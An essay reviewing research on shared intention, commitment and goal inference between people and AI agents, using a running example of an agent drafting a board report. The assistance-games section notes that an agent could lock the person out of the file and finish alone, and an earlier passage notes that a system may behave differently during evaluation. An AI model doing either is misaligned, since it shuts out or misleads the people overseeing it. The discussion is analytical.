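Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat functional intention as a matter of degree, which helps with the thermostat. In their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT), an evaluator gives a system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

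- *Purpose* (P): it works towards a stable objective.
- *Foresight* (F): it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- *Volition* (V): it starts things that no prompt asked for.
- *Temporal commitment* (T): it persists over time and through disturbances.
- *Coherence* (C): its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5, and it places the system on one of five levels. Level 0 covers scores below 1.0, level 3 starts at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. As an example, Chiappetta and Mahari give a score of about 3.0 to an imaginary system that drafts commercial contracts, revises them without instruction and keeps the clauses consistent from one draft to the next.

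The five dimensions describe the intentions of a single actor, and none of them involves a partner. An agent that kept polishing the report after the person had abandoned it could score well for temporal commitment, although Bratman's fourth building block requires it to stop. Averaging the scores also hides gaps. A system with full marks on four dimensions and none for volition would score 3.2 and reach level 3, yet it would never look for the missing sales figures unless somebody told it to. To test for shared intention, a tester would have to change the partner's plans and observe how the system responded.

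Chiappetta and Mahari describe FIT as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that different raters would give the same system similar scores, and a system might show intentional structure during evaluation that it lacks in ordinary use. They also want developers to keep systems within levels that suit the context, such as 1 or 2, rather than treat a high score as an achievement, because a long chain of decisions by an agent can leave no human clearly responsible for the harm it does. Some of the features that would make an agent a better partner would therefore also be reasons to supervise it more closely.

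### Partners with simpler minds

Another way to defend artificial partners is to require less of them. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, argues that creatures can act together without being planners. He has small children and animals in mind, not machines, and he imagines four creatures, each with more mental abilities than the one before.

Creature 1 has beliefs and desires, but no desires about what others do and no understanding of their minds. Two such creatures can only act in parallel, each doing what it most wants given what the other is doing. Creature 2 can also want the other to do its part, which Asarnow calls a "taste for sociality", so it may coax the other or clear an obstacle from the other's path. Creature 3 has beliefs and desires about the other's beliefs and desires. It can want its companion to come along because the companion wants to, which rules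 out dragging the companion along. It can also want neither of them to do anything incompatible with what the other most wants, and this desire plays roughly the same role as Bratman's meshing sub-plans.

Asarnow argues that if two planners who go for a spontaneous walk are exercising shared agency, so are two of these creatures when all goes well. Their desires coordinate the walk and give them a basis for bargaining about the route. They cannot plan ahead together, so they could never organise a party. But planning ahead together is also unnecessary for two people Bratman himself describes, who run into each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street, chat as they walk, and part at 59th.

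One worry is that a creature whose desires suddenly change may wander off without being irrational, whereas a planner who drops an intention for no reason is irrational. Asarnow replies that planners are often irrational and can still go for walks together. For anyone not satisfied by this, he adds Creature 4, which makes decisions about what to do now or very soon. These decisions last a short time, and rationality requires them to fit the creature's beliefs and desires.

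This doesn't refute Yan, because even the simplest of these creatures has real desires, and whether an AI agent has any is part of the dispute. Asarnow does show that a partner might need much less than an adult's psychology. By his standards, an AI agent may be an odd case, because it can break a week's work into steps, which none of his creatures can, but may have no taste for sociality. An agent whose only goal is a finished report has no reason to want the person to take part in preparing it.

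Asarnow pairs each creature with another of its own kind, but partners in real life are often unequal. When a father and his two-year-old put the toys away, he does the planning, notices when she loses interest, and finds a way to regain it. This is an asymmetric joint action, in which one partner meets more of the conditions for sharing an intention than the other. Laurence's account, as Zhang and Varshney present it, allows something similar. Some suitably placed member must know what the group is trying to do, and others can defer to that member as long as their actions make sense given the group's aim.

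In working on a report with an agent, a person could keep track of the report's purpose, watch for places where their plans diverge, and decide when to stop. The agent would do work that she could explain by that purpose, and check with her when it was unsure. It must still contribute something, or she is only using a tool. A reasonable minimum is that its plans respond to hers and that it stops when she does. Zhang and Varshney would object that only a conscious being can defer, but an agent can at least check with somebody who knows better, whether reliably or unreliably.

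The arrangement also depends on the stronger partner knowing she is the stronger one. The father does not expect the child to remember which box the bricks go in, but the person may well think the agent is tracking what the board needs, and so stop tracking it herself.

### Designing for a sense of commitment

Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, set aside the question of authenticity and start from commitment in the strict sense. One person assures another that they will do something, the other acknowledges the assurance, and both know that this has happened. If Susie tells Jennifer that she will pick up the children from school and Jennifer says thank you, Susie is obliged to pick them up.

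Many people will feel that robots cannot keep commitments. Keeping a commitment means resisting a tempting alternative, and it is hard to see how a robot could resist the option it is programmed to value most. If its programmers make it value keeping commitments most, it seems to be following its program rather than honouring a commitment. Michael and Salice leave this puzzle unsolved. They propose that engineers design robots that people interact with *as though* commitments were in place, whatever those people would say if asked.

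Michael and Salice illustrate how this happens between people with two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who always smoke together on a balcony during the afternoon break, though they never agreed to. If Polly misses a day, she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation. She may feel this more strongly after three years than after three weeks, and more strongly still if Pam has stopped carrying a lighter because Polly always brings one. Michael and Salice use cases like this to define a sense of commitment. Pam wants an outcome to which Polly's contribution is crucial. Pam has a sense that Polly is committed to the extent that she expects the contribution for that reason. Polly has a sense of being committed to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that Pam expects it.

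Commitment between a person and a robot can take four forms. The person may feel committed to the robot, or feel that the robot is committed to her. The robot may be moved to contribute by registering that she expects it to, or may itself expect a contribution from her. Michael and Salice suggest six things for designers to work on: the robot's reputation, its emotions or states that do the same job, eye contact, predictable movements, close coordination, and mutual support. In an experiment they report, two people clearing up sand seemed to create a stronger sense of commitment when they passed buckets along than when they worked side by side. A museum robot called Rackham already showed some support for its partners. It agreed with visitors to guide them through an exhibition, checked that they were following, and waited if they fell behind.

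Rackham's waiting is useful whatever the visitors feel about it, and so would be an agent whose work responded to what a person was counting on. But eye contact or a good reputation could also make her feel that the agent was committed even if nothing in it responded to her expectations. Michael and Salice acknowledge that a person's sense of commitment may not match the agent's behaviour, and mention a man who gets angry with his phone, as if it had betrayed him, when it fails to give him the address of a party. They hope that a sense of commitment will make people readier to rely on robots in rescue work and operating theatres, where it would be dangerous for people to feel that a robot was more committed than its behaviour justified.

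### What people feel when they act with a machine

Psychologists have studied a related feeling, the sense of joint agency. Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues define it in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* as the control people feel over their own and their partner's actions when they act together. Some of the best-known work uses iCub, a humanoid robot. In *When performing actions with robots*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the feeling depends on people seeing the robot as having intentions. According to CORDIS's *What is key to working harmoniously with robots*, they combined behavioural measures with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity.

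People felt a sense of joint agency with the robot when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent. EEG recordings showed that, in this condition, people's brains processed the sensory consequences of their own actions and the robot's in a similar way, which may explain the effect. Navare and Ciardo's team attributes this similarity to people predicting both sets of consequences with similar accuracy.

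How people understood the robot therefore affected what they felt, and Stenzel and colleagues isolated this effect more clearly with the joint Simon task. People are slower to press a button on one side when the signal appears on the other. This interference largely disappears when someone works alone with a single button, and returns when a partner works the other one. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* reports that the interference also returned with a robot partner when people believed the robot made its own decisions using cameras and a neural network in its body. It did not return when they believed an outside computer triggered the robot's responses, although the robot looked and moved the same in both cases.

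That paper argues that people who believed in the outside computer no longer saw the robot as the source of the button presses, so they were withholding a kind of agency more basic than intention. Whichever explanation is right, the difference came from what people believed about the robot.

A machine that seems to be an agent can also reduce people's sense of control over the outcomes of their own actions. In the first of three experiments in Ciardo (2020), *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces ones own sense of agency*, people who acted successfully felt less control over the outcome when a robot could also have acted but had not than when they worked alone. An air pump with the same influence on the task did not reduce this feeling, but a human partner reduced it about as much as a robot did.

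Other researchers infer the feeling from how people judge time. People tend to experience a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and psychologists use this "intentional binding" as a sign of felt agency. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, people judged where a clock hand had been at the moment of an action, and their errors showed binding for iCub's actions as well as their own. The machine's body also seems to matter. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, the 28 participants' sense of agency dropped sharply when their partner was a bare servomotor. But binding may not mean the same thing with every partner, since *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that it tracked the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person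 worked with a computer.

### Two scales for teamwork

Those experiments concern short physical actions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for a wider range of joint work. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers eight features of a good partner in joint activity, such as being predictable, open to direction and clear about its state, with statements like "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each on the team as a whole, one's own contribution and the partner's contribution. People respond to both on a scale from 1 to 6.

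Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Each student played two games with a human partner, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The students learned which partners were human only after playing, just before filling in the questionnaires. In the second study, 182 people recruited online checked articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot, including one that simplified the text when they wanted only corrections. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner only on cooperativity, because Attig and colleagues judged that the planner had too little agency for teaming to arise.

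The card game gave these average ratings:

| | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming, all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| One's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On both scales, the partners ranked in the order Attig and colleagues had predicted. People found the human partner slightly more cooperative than the rule-based program, but the difference in overall teaming was not statistically significant. The two were evidently close, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that they felt the same to the students, who knew by then which was which.

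The answers on cooperativity were highly consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.93. It was 0.88 for the teaming scale as a whole, but only 0.55 for the statements about one's own contribution. People rated their own efforts highly whoever they were playing with, so these statements may reflect a generally good opinion of oneself. Both scales also correlated strongly with almost everything Attig and colleagues compared them with, most strongly with how competent the partner seemed, so someone who calls an agent a good teammate may mean little more than that it is good at the task.

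### Why feeling like partners is not enough

People's ratings don't show whether the machine has anything like an intention to act with them. In Stenzel's experiment, people's responses to the robot changed although the robot itself did not. In Hanabi, people rated their partners differently even though all of them were playing for the highest joint score. The learning program got poor ratings because its style of play was hard to interpret, not because it had a different goal.

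The questionnaires also cannot establish that a system is enough of an agent to be a partner. Attig and colleagues had to decide this about the trip planner before choosing which scale to use. They also dropped the statement that the partner "was able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal", which was the closest to Bratman's requirement about sub-plans. Answers to it did not fit well with answers to the other statements, and people were unsure how to rate it. Hanabi players share one goal by design, so they had little chance to see what a partner would do if their goals differed.

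The person working on the board's report could be in a similar position on Wednesday. The agent answers promptly, fits its edits around hers and reminds her about the sales figures, and she may feel that they make a good team. She would feel the same whether the agent was tracking what she needed or only what she had typed on Monday. She would learn more by mentioning that the board has ten minutes for the item and seeing whether the agent shortens the report.

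## How do a person and an agent come to hold the same goal?

A person can correct an agent's idea of the goal by telling it, for example, that the board has only ten minutes for her report. The agent might also have inferred that she wanted a shorter report when she kept cutting sections from the draft. People who work together rely on both agreement and inference, and researchers have built formal models of each.

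### SharedPlans

In the SharedPlans model, partners start with an incomplete plan and fill it in together. Grosz and Kraus wanted a specification for computer agents that could collaborate with people (*Collaborative plans for complex group action*, 1996). In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

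On this model, a group has a collaborative plan for an action when its members have three things:

1. They mutually believe in a recipe for the action, meaning a set of smaller actions that together amount to doing it. The recipe may be partial.
2. Each intends that the whole action be done, and that the others succeed in their parts of it.
3. They have plans for the parts: an individual plan for a part that one member does alone, and a further collaborative plan for a part they do together.

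Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes his lasagna. But if there is only one suitable pan, they can't both use it at once, so each has to watch for such conflicts and tell the other about them. Both must know the details of how the dessert is made.

The second item uses an unusual kind of intention. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, but she can only intend *that* Dan's lasagna succeed. Grosz and Sidner's 1990 version could not adequately express this commitment to a partner's success, and Grosz and Kraus added it. They say the result has the features Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity.

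SharedPlans also allows the plan to be incomplete. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the partners may not have decided who will do a particular part. Someone who has just bought a bicycle in a box may know only that there are instructions inside, and even that counts as a partial plan for building it. Partners can also contract out a part, such as the dessert, to someone else. They complete the plan as they talk and learn more, and revise it if they turn out to be wrong about something. Cohen and Levesque's joint persistent goal mostly determines when partners may stop, whereas SharedPlans describes how they get from a bare agreement to a plan they can carry out.

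On Monday, the person and her agent have a very partial plan. Suppose they agree that she will get the sales figures, the agent will draft the main text, and they will write the summary together. When they reach the summary, they must settle its details, and they will probably discuss who will read it. But the main text belongs to the agent's individual plan, as the lasagna belongs to Dan's. The agent can draft it for the auditors while sincerely intending that the report be done and that she succeed in her part. So it matters which details the partners treat as joint. For them to treat the length of the text as joint, one of them would first have to suspect that they might disagree about it.

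Grosz and Kraus meant their logic to guide designers, for instance by showing what information partners have to establish and communicate, rather than to be run directly by a computer. Lochbaum's *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* used it to interpret conversation. The listener has to work out whether each remark starts a new stretch of the conversation, contributes to the current one or completes it. If a person says "the board has ten minutes" while she and the agent are discussing a chart, she may be talking about the chart or the whole report. The agent therefore has to infer her purpose even when she is telling it what she wants.

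### Dividing the work and repairing the plan

In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) uses Bratman's account to work out what designers should build into agents. The running example is two flatmates cleaning their living room. They have to agree on how to do it and who does what, which means comparing what each can do with what the job demands. They may also have to make their sub-plans mesh, for instance by agreeing on which cleaning products to use.

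Suppose John and Bob agree that John will vacuum before work and Bob will mop in the evening, and they have no further contact. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation". Their plans mesh, but neither responds to what the other does, so it falls short of full collaboration. Work with AI agents easily takes this form. A person gives an agent instructions before she goes home and collects a draft in the morning. If they misunderstood each other, the agent can spend all night building on the mistake.

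Partners who stay in contact can repair a plan as they go. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes a person and a robot who face each other across a table and build a stack of four blocks with a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the blocks and one of two pyramids. They may be unsure whether they want the same thing (motivational uncertainty). They may want the same thing but be unsure how to achieve it or who should place the pyramid (instrumental uncertainty). Or they may be unsure how much of this is common ground. The person and the agent on Monday also have a problem with common ground, but neither is uncertain about it, because she takes it for granted that the agent knows who the readers are.

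To deal with such problems, the robot has to keep and update separate models of itself and its partner. Either may see a block that the other cannot. Suppose the person drops a block on the robot's side of the table. The robot could put the block within her reach so that she can finish her move, which Clodic and colleagues call dyadic adjustment. Or the robot itself could put the block on the stack, which is triadic adjustment because it adapts to the joint goal as well as to her action.

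Triadic adjustment is often more helpful, but it depends on the agent having the right goal. If the person leaves a paragraph half finished, an agent might complete it or hand it back with a note. An agent that wrongly thinks the auditors will read the report may complete the paragraph with three pages on accounting methods, which would do more damage than handing it back.

Clodic and colleagues say much less about how a person and a robot would negotiate. They ask how the two could reason together, show they are ready to commit, or end a commitment, but leave these questions open. Their example has the person set up the task, perhaps with a command, and leaves out the details. Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to discuss a plan, but the machine still has to act on what it and the person agreed.

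### Negotiation without common ground

Wallis (2021), in *Mind Reading at Work*, thinks that partners in a conversation keep separate models of what they are talking about and negotiate between them. According to Wallis, early researchers in language processing assumed that all people already share a model of the world detailed enough to decode language. They found they would have to write down an enormous amount of knowledge, and the programme failed. A common response, which Wallis rejects, is that people build the shared model during the conversation.

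Suppose someone rings a pizzeria's automated system and says only "Peperoni, peppers, no olives". The system has a library of behaviours, each labelled with the goal it achieves. The behaviour that best matches the caller's words has slots for wanted and unwanted toppings, and is labelled "order a pizza". The system can therefore reply that the caller wants to order a pizza, and read back the toppings. The order still goes through, even though the caller may be picturing a pizza and the system has only a procedure for making one.

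This method will sometimes produce bad guesses, and Wallis relies on ordinary conversation to correct them. Listeners don't notice a reply that fits what came before, but they look for an explanation when one doesn't. A customer who asks whether a shop sells stamps and hears "First or second class?" understands immediately that it does. When listeners can't find an explanation, they signal that something is wrong, and the speaker can correct it. A system that takes part in this process can risk a wrong guess. For example, if the caller says "absolutely no olives", it might ask whether olive oil is all right. The caller may find this odd, but the system can explain that it was checking for allergies.

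Wallis makes a good case that partners can cooperate without representing their goal in the same way, but not that they can do without common ground. In the example, the caller and the system share the knowledge that he wants this pizza once the system has read back the order and he has said yes. The example also depends on somebody having already put the right goal in the library, and Wallis presents it as a design, without an experiment.

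A harder problem for Wallis is that repair starts only when something sounds odd. If the agent replies on Monday, "You want the report ready for Friday. I'll start drafting," the person hears nothing strange and does not object. She goes on thinking of the board, while the agent thinks of the auditors. SharedPlans allows the same mistake, because partners cannot settle a detail that neither has thought to raise. Her behaviour over the next few days may still give the agent a clue.

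### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

Goal inference means working out a partner's goal from what the partner does or says. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible goal *g* after the agent has observed an action *a*:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

Here P(g) is the probability the agent gave the goal before seeing the person do *a*, and P(a | g) is how likely she would be to do *a* if she had that goal. The sum in the denominator runs over all the goals the agent is considering, so that their new probabilities add up to 1.

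The agent has no evidence about whether the report is for the board or the auditors, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Then the person deletes a section. Suppose she would delete it with probability 0.6 if she wanted the board version, and 0.2 if she wanted the auditors' version.

| Goal | Before | Probability of the deletion | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board version | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
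| Auditors' version | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.40, and 0.30 / 0.40 is 0.75. The agent should now think the board version three times as likely as the other, because someone who wants the board version is three times as likely to make a deletion. An action equally likely under both goals would not change the agent's estimate. Any behaviour that is more likely under one goal than the other can serve as evidence, including, in principle, a frown or a curt message.

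If she deletes another section and the same probabilities apply, the probability of the board version rises to 0.9, assuming the second deletion is independent evidence. But she may have cut both sections because they came from an old template, in which case the agent is counting the same evidence twice.

The result also depends on the agent's starting probabilities. If she usually writes for the auditors, the agent might start with a probability of only 0.2 for the board version, and one deletion would raise it to about 0.43. The agent can also only choose among the goals on its list. If she is really writing for the press and the agent has not considered this, it will still give the board version a probability of 0.75.

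*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) found that researchers often used Bayesian methods to infer people's goals. The probabilities in these methods are explicit, so people can inspect them, but the results depend heavily on the researcher's modelling choices and on the starting probabilities. The main alternative is to train a neural network to infer goals directly from observations. This requires fewer explicit assumptions but much more data, and good data about people working with robots are hard to collect.

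Jain and Argall, whose work Hoffman and colleagues discuss, apply such inferences to shared autonomy, in which a person directs an assistive robot through controls that convey her wishes imperfectly. The robot keeps a probability for each goal she might want it to pursue. It updates these probabilities from several sources, such as her nonverbal actions and how near she is to a possible goal, and then selects the most probable goal.

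Hoffman and colleagues focused on about three years of research, mostly with physical robots. They found that the systems generally worked in narrow domains and predicted only a short way ahead. People also adapt to whatever a robot does, so inferences about them soon go out of date. If the person sees that the agent shortens everything after she makes a cut, she may start leaving in paragraphs she would otherwise have removed, so her deletions would no longer mean what they did before.

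### Assistance games

The agent gives the board version a probability of 0.75, so it still has a one in four chance of being wrong. An assistance game is a formal model of how an agent should serve a human goal that it is uncertain about. The person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The agent learns about her goal from her actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given what it has learned so far.

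For a single decision, this means weighing what each action would be worth under each goal by how probable the goal is. Suppose the agent has an hour to spend, and these are the values to the person of three ways of spending it:

| Next hour's work | If she wants the board version | If she wants the auditors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-page summary | 10 | 0 |
| Write an appendix on methods | 0 | 10 |
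| Check the tables | 6 | 6 |

Before the deletion, the summary and the appendix each have an expected value of 5, so the agent should check the tables, which are useful either way. After the deletion, the summary's expected value is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the agent should write the summary instead. In a longer game, the agent would also have to consider what it might learn from each action. The person may choose actions that make her goal clearer, and the agent may ask what it is when the answer would be worth the interruption.

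If an agent like this learns before she does that the board meeting is cancelled, it has evidence that she may no longer want the report. It then has a reason to stop and a reason to tell her, since she would otherwise waste two days. Under Smith and Cohen's request and confirmation, an agent whose only reason was her instruction was not obliged to do either.

Still, playing an assistance game is not the same as sharing an intention. The agent's underlying aim is to give her what she wants, and the board version is only its current estimate of that. The model does not require her to have any intention about the agent. She may reveal her goal to get a better report, but she has not committed to telling the agent if she changes her mind.

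The partners' intentions do not have to interlock in Bratman's sense either, because an agent in an assistance game will keep the person involved only if this serves what she values. If she would be happy with any good report, the agent could lock her out of the file, finish alone, and still earn the highest possible reward under the model.

Partners who share an intention can also bargain over what to do, like the painters choosing between green and purple, but the agent has no preference of its own to argue for. In the simplest form of the game, the person also knows her goal from the start and keeps it. This fits someone who wants a short report and forgot to say so, but it is a poor model of someone who works out what the report is for while writing it, perhaps because the agent has pointed out that the figures raise a different question.

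### What the person infers about the agent

The person also draws conclusions about the agent. If she sees it making large, simple charts, she may infer that it is preparing something for the board and start on the speaking notes. An agent can anticipate such inferences and take them into account.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI agent who have to put out a fire. They need an extinguisher and a hydrant, and each can fetch one. The person is closer to the hydrant. If the agent expects her to go there whatever it does, it has to make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if she will notice where it is heading and adjust, it can set off for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her. This may be efficient, but the agent has decided who does what by moving first.

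Yu and colleagues define the agent's intention simply as the goal it is trying to reach, which is much less than Bratman requires. They model the person as an observer who applies Bayes' rule to the agent's moves. She assumes that the agent is pursuing its own goal without thinking about her. After a series of moves, her belief that the agent has goal *g* is proportional to

λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

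where λ(g) is her belief before she sees anything, and π(a | s, g) is how likely she thinks an agent with that goal would be to make move *a* in situation *s*. The full equation also contains the probability of each new situation given the previous one. This does not depend on the goal, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

They tested the idea with a game in which a person and an agent need to come to hold the same goal. On an eight-by-eight grid, the person can reach a star or a triangle, and the agent can reach a different star or triangle. The pair score only if they end up at matching shapes without colliding. They move at the same time and cannot talk, but each can see where the other goes.

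In the first experiment, Yu and colleagues recruited 190 people online to play 30 rounds each and told them which goal to reach. A model that assumed people always take the shortest route predicted 45% of the moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 79%. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in the report example would have to come from a model of this kind, and an agent that assumed people edit perfectly could get them badly wrong.

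In the second experiment, 300 people watched four to eight moves and guessed where each player was going. When the agent took the shortest route, or moved as people had in the first experiment, participants guessed its goal correctly 55% to 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. Yu and colleagues then trained agents with an extra reward for moves that made their goal easier to infer. Participants guessed these agents' goals more accurately, and did best when the training used the learned model of how people move.

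Before the final experiment, Yu and colleagues paired several agents with simulated people. One agent had trained with copies of itself. Another, the behaviour agent, had trained with the learned model of human moves. The belief agent had trained with simulated people who also tried to infer its goal. These are the average team scores over 10,000 layouts:

| Simulated person | Agent trained with copies of itself | Behaviour agent | Belief agent |
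|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by playing with copies of itself | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Moves like people, ignores the agent's goal | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Moves like people, infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief agent had a clear advantage only when its partner was trying to infer its goal. With a partner who ignored its goal, it did worse than the behaviour agent. The experiment with real people could therefore have turned out differently, because they might not have behaved like the simulated partners in the bottom row.

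In that experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents: the three in the table and two that had trained with varied populations of partners. This time nobody told the players which goal to choose, and they earned a small bonus whenever they and the agent reached the same shape. The belief agent's teams did best, with a statistically significant lead over the behaviour agent's teams (p < 0.0001). Teams with the agent that had trained with copies of itself did worst.

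This is good evidence that an agent can coordinate better if it considers how people will interpret its actions. It is a little surprising that people benefit from inferring the agent's goal, since they were so bad at it in the second experiment. Perhaps the belief agent learned to move in ways they could read, but the final experiment does not separate this explanation from others.

A task with two shapes on a grid is also much simpler than a week's work on a report, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing in more realistic settings. They assume that people keep interpreting the agent in the same way, but someone who has worked with an agent for months may interpret it quite differently from someone new to it.

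### Keeping a goal shared over long tasks

The grid games last at most 20 moves, so the goal has little time to change. In longer work, partners who agreed on a goal can gradually stop sharing it. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "coordination continuity" for how far partners keep a workable basis for acting together as the work develops. The paper is particularly concerned with written goals and plans, because a file can stay the same while its significance changes. If the board postpones its decision on Wednesday, the file will still contain Monday's instructions for the agent to help the board decide.

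They studied three groups at work in 2026. The first was a small scientific team that kept its notes and specifications where both people and agents could read them. Before an analysis, the agent sometimes asked the team a series of questions, and three members gave three different answers to one of them. The team could then discuss the difference, but much of what they said never reached the agent. When they passed on code that an agent had written, they often left out the reasons behind it.

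The second was a team of machine learning researchers who sometimes believed they had the same objective when they disagreed slightly about priorities or what would count as success. Often nobody noticed until the next meeting. When they used agents, they produced more work between meetings, and each person understood a smaller share of it.

Lindley and colleagues also studied their own team, whose shared environment held goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings. The agents looked at the goals and specifications first, but these often didn't change when the team's thinking did. The newer thinking might be in the transcripts, but there were so many that people found it hard to tell what the agents were relying on.

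Lindley and colleagues used these cases and earlier research to develop a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. Partners establish a basis for their work and act on it. Their interpretations then drift apart, and sometimes they need to rebuild. The researchers suggest that a system should help people and agents see whether a goal is still current, whether later work has superseded it, and who accepts it. To avoid constant interruptions, the system should prompt them to rebuild mainly at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a doubtful goal or plan and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. For the report, it might prompt them just before the agent circulates it to the board, but not before every change to a paragraph.

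The cases show that drift happened in these groups, but the groups were small and one consisted of the researchers themselves. Lindley and colleagues say that the cases informed their framework and did not test it, so it is not yet known whether checks at consequential moments would keep goals aligned, or whether people would find them worth the trouble. They cite a test by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that giving agents context files raised costs and did not generally make the agents more successful. This supports the claim that written context is not enough, but it does not show whether the proposed remedy works.

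Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, worry that partners may also agree too quickly. They picture joint work, which they call "collaboration flow", as a path from the centre of a disc to its edge. Distance from the centre represents how much of the task the partners have completed, and direction represents the kind of solution they are heading for. Partners who are aligned in understanding each other, wanting the work to move forward and preferring the same path may reach the edge quickly, but with a mediocre solution. For example, a person and an agent who settle at once on ten bullet points could finish early with a report that misses the board's main question.

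Li and colleagues therefore want agents to introduce some friction at critical points instead of always deferring to people. They also want researchers to judge joint work by its process as well as its result, and not to treat every return to an earlier idea as a failure.

Li and colleagues have not tested this advice, though it seems sensible. Their "preliminary findings" are deductions from their own framework, and they describe the discussion as conceptual and the geometry as a metaphor. One deduction is particularly weak. They argue that the process and the outcome of joint work are structurally independent because distance and direction are independent coordinates on a disc. But this property of discs doesn't show that process and outcome are independent in practice. They will be related if, for example, good solutions usually take more backtracking to find.

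Lindley and colleagues accept that some differences between partners are productive, and would repair only those that make the partners' actions incompatible. Their recommendation could still conflict with the other paper's, which is to preserve some differences. For example, the person and the agent may improve the report by arguing over whether to open with sales or costs, but if she is writing for the board and the agent for the auditors, they need to find out soon. Neither paper has yet tested a way for an agent to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart during the work.

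## What can a person's emotion tell an agent about the joint goal?

A person may react to a difference between her goal and an agent's before either of them notices it. If the agent puts back a table that she cut from a report, she may be annoyed well before she realises that the agent is writing for the wrong readers. An observer can use a psychological theory of how emotions depend on goals to infer from her reaction what she wants.

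### From goals to emotions and back

According to appraisal theories, a person's emotions come from how she evaluates, or appraises, an event against her goals and beliefs, so the same event can cause different emotions in different people. When a train is cancelled, a commuter on her way to an interview may be furious while a schoolboy on his way to an exam is delighted. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists some of the things people evaluate: whether they got what they wanted, who caused the event, whether they could have influenced it, and how likely it was.

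A person's emotion depends on how she judges an outcome. In the version of appraisal theory used in *Reading People’s Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, joy requires only that the outcome serve her goals, and sadness only that it obstruct them. To feel anger, she must also think somebody else is to blame, and to feel regret, she must think she is to blame herself. Other versions use slightly different criteria. In *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, for example, an angry person differs from a sad one partly in feeling able to cope with the obstacle.

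De Melo's team describe appraisal as a function that takes an event and a mental state and gives an emotion. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can try to infer the mental state by running the function backwards, a process the team call reverse appraisal. This rarely gives a single answer, since several mental states may lead to the same emotion. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the result as a probability, P(b, d | e, o), where *b* and *d* are the person's beliefs and desires, *e* is her emotion and *o* is the outcome she is reacting to.

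If the agent restores the table and the person looks angry, she probably didn't want it back and blames the agent. If she looks regretful instead, she may have realised she shouldn't have cut it, which would suggest the report is for the auditors after all. An agent that could only tell pleasure from displeasure would miss this difference. People seem to make the same distinction. In the three scenario studies in *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, participants held someone more responsible for a situation if he expressed regret, and held a third person more responsible if he expressed anger.

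The observer relies on his own theory of how other people's emotions work, and he may be wrong. In an example from Ong and colleagues, Bob knows that Sally has received a glowing performance review. If he mistakenly thinks she had already heard about it, he won't expect her to be surprised, and when she is, he may attribute her surprise to something other than the review.

### What people infer from a face

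Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested how well people infer what someone believes and wants from their emotional expression. In their story, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want John to live or to die, and may believe that he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a picture of Grace's face as she heard the news, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of desire and belief was.

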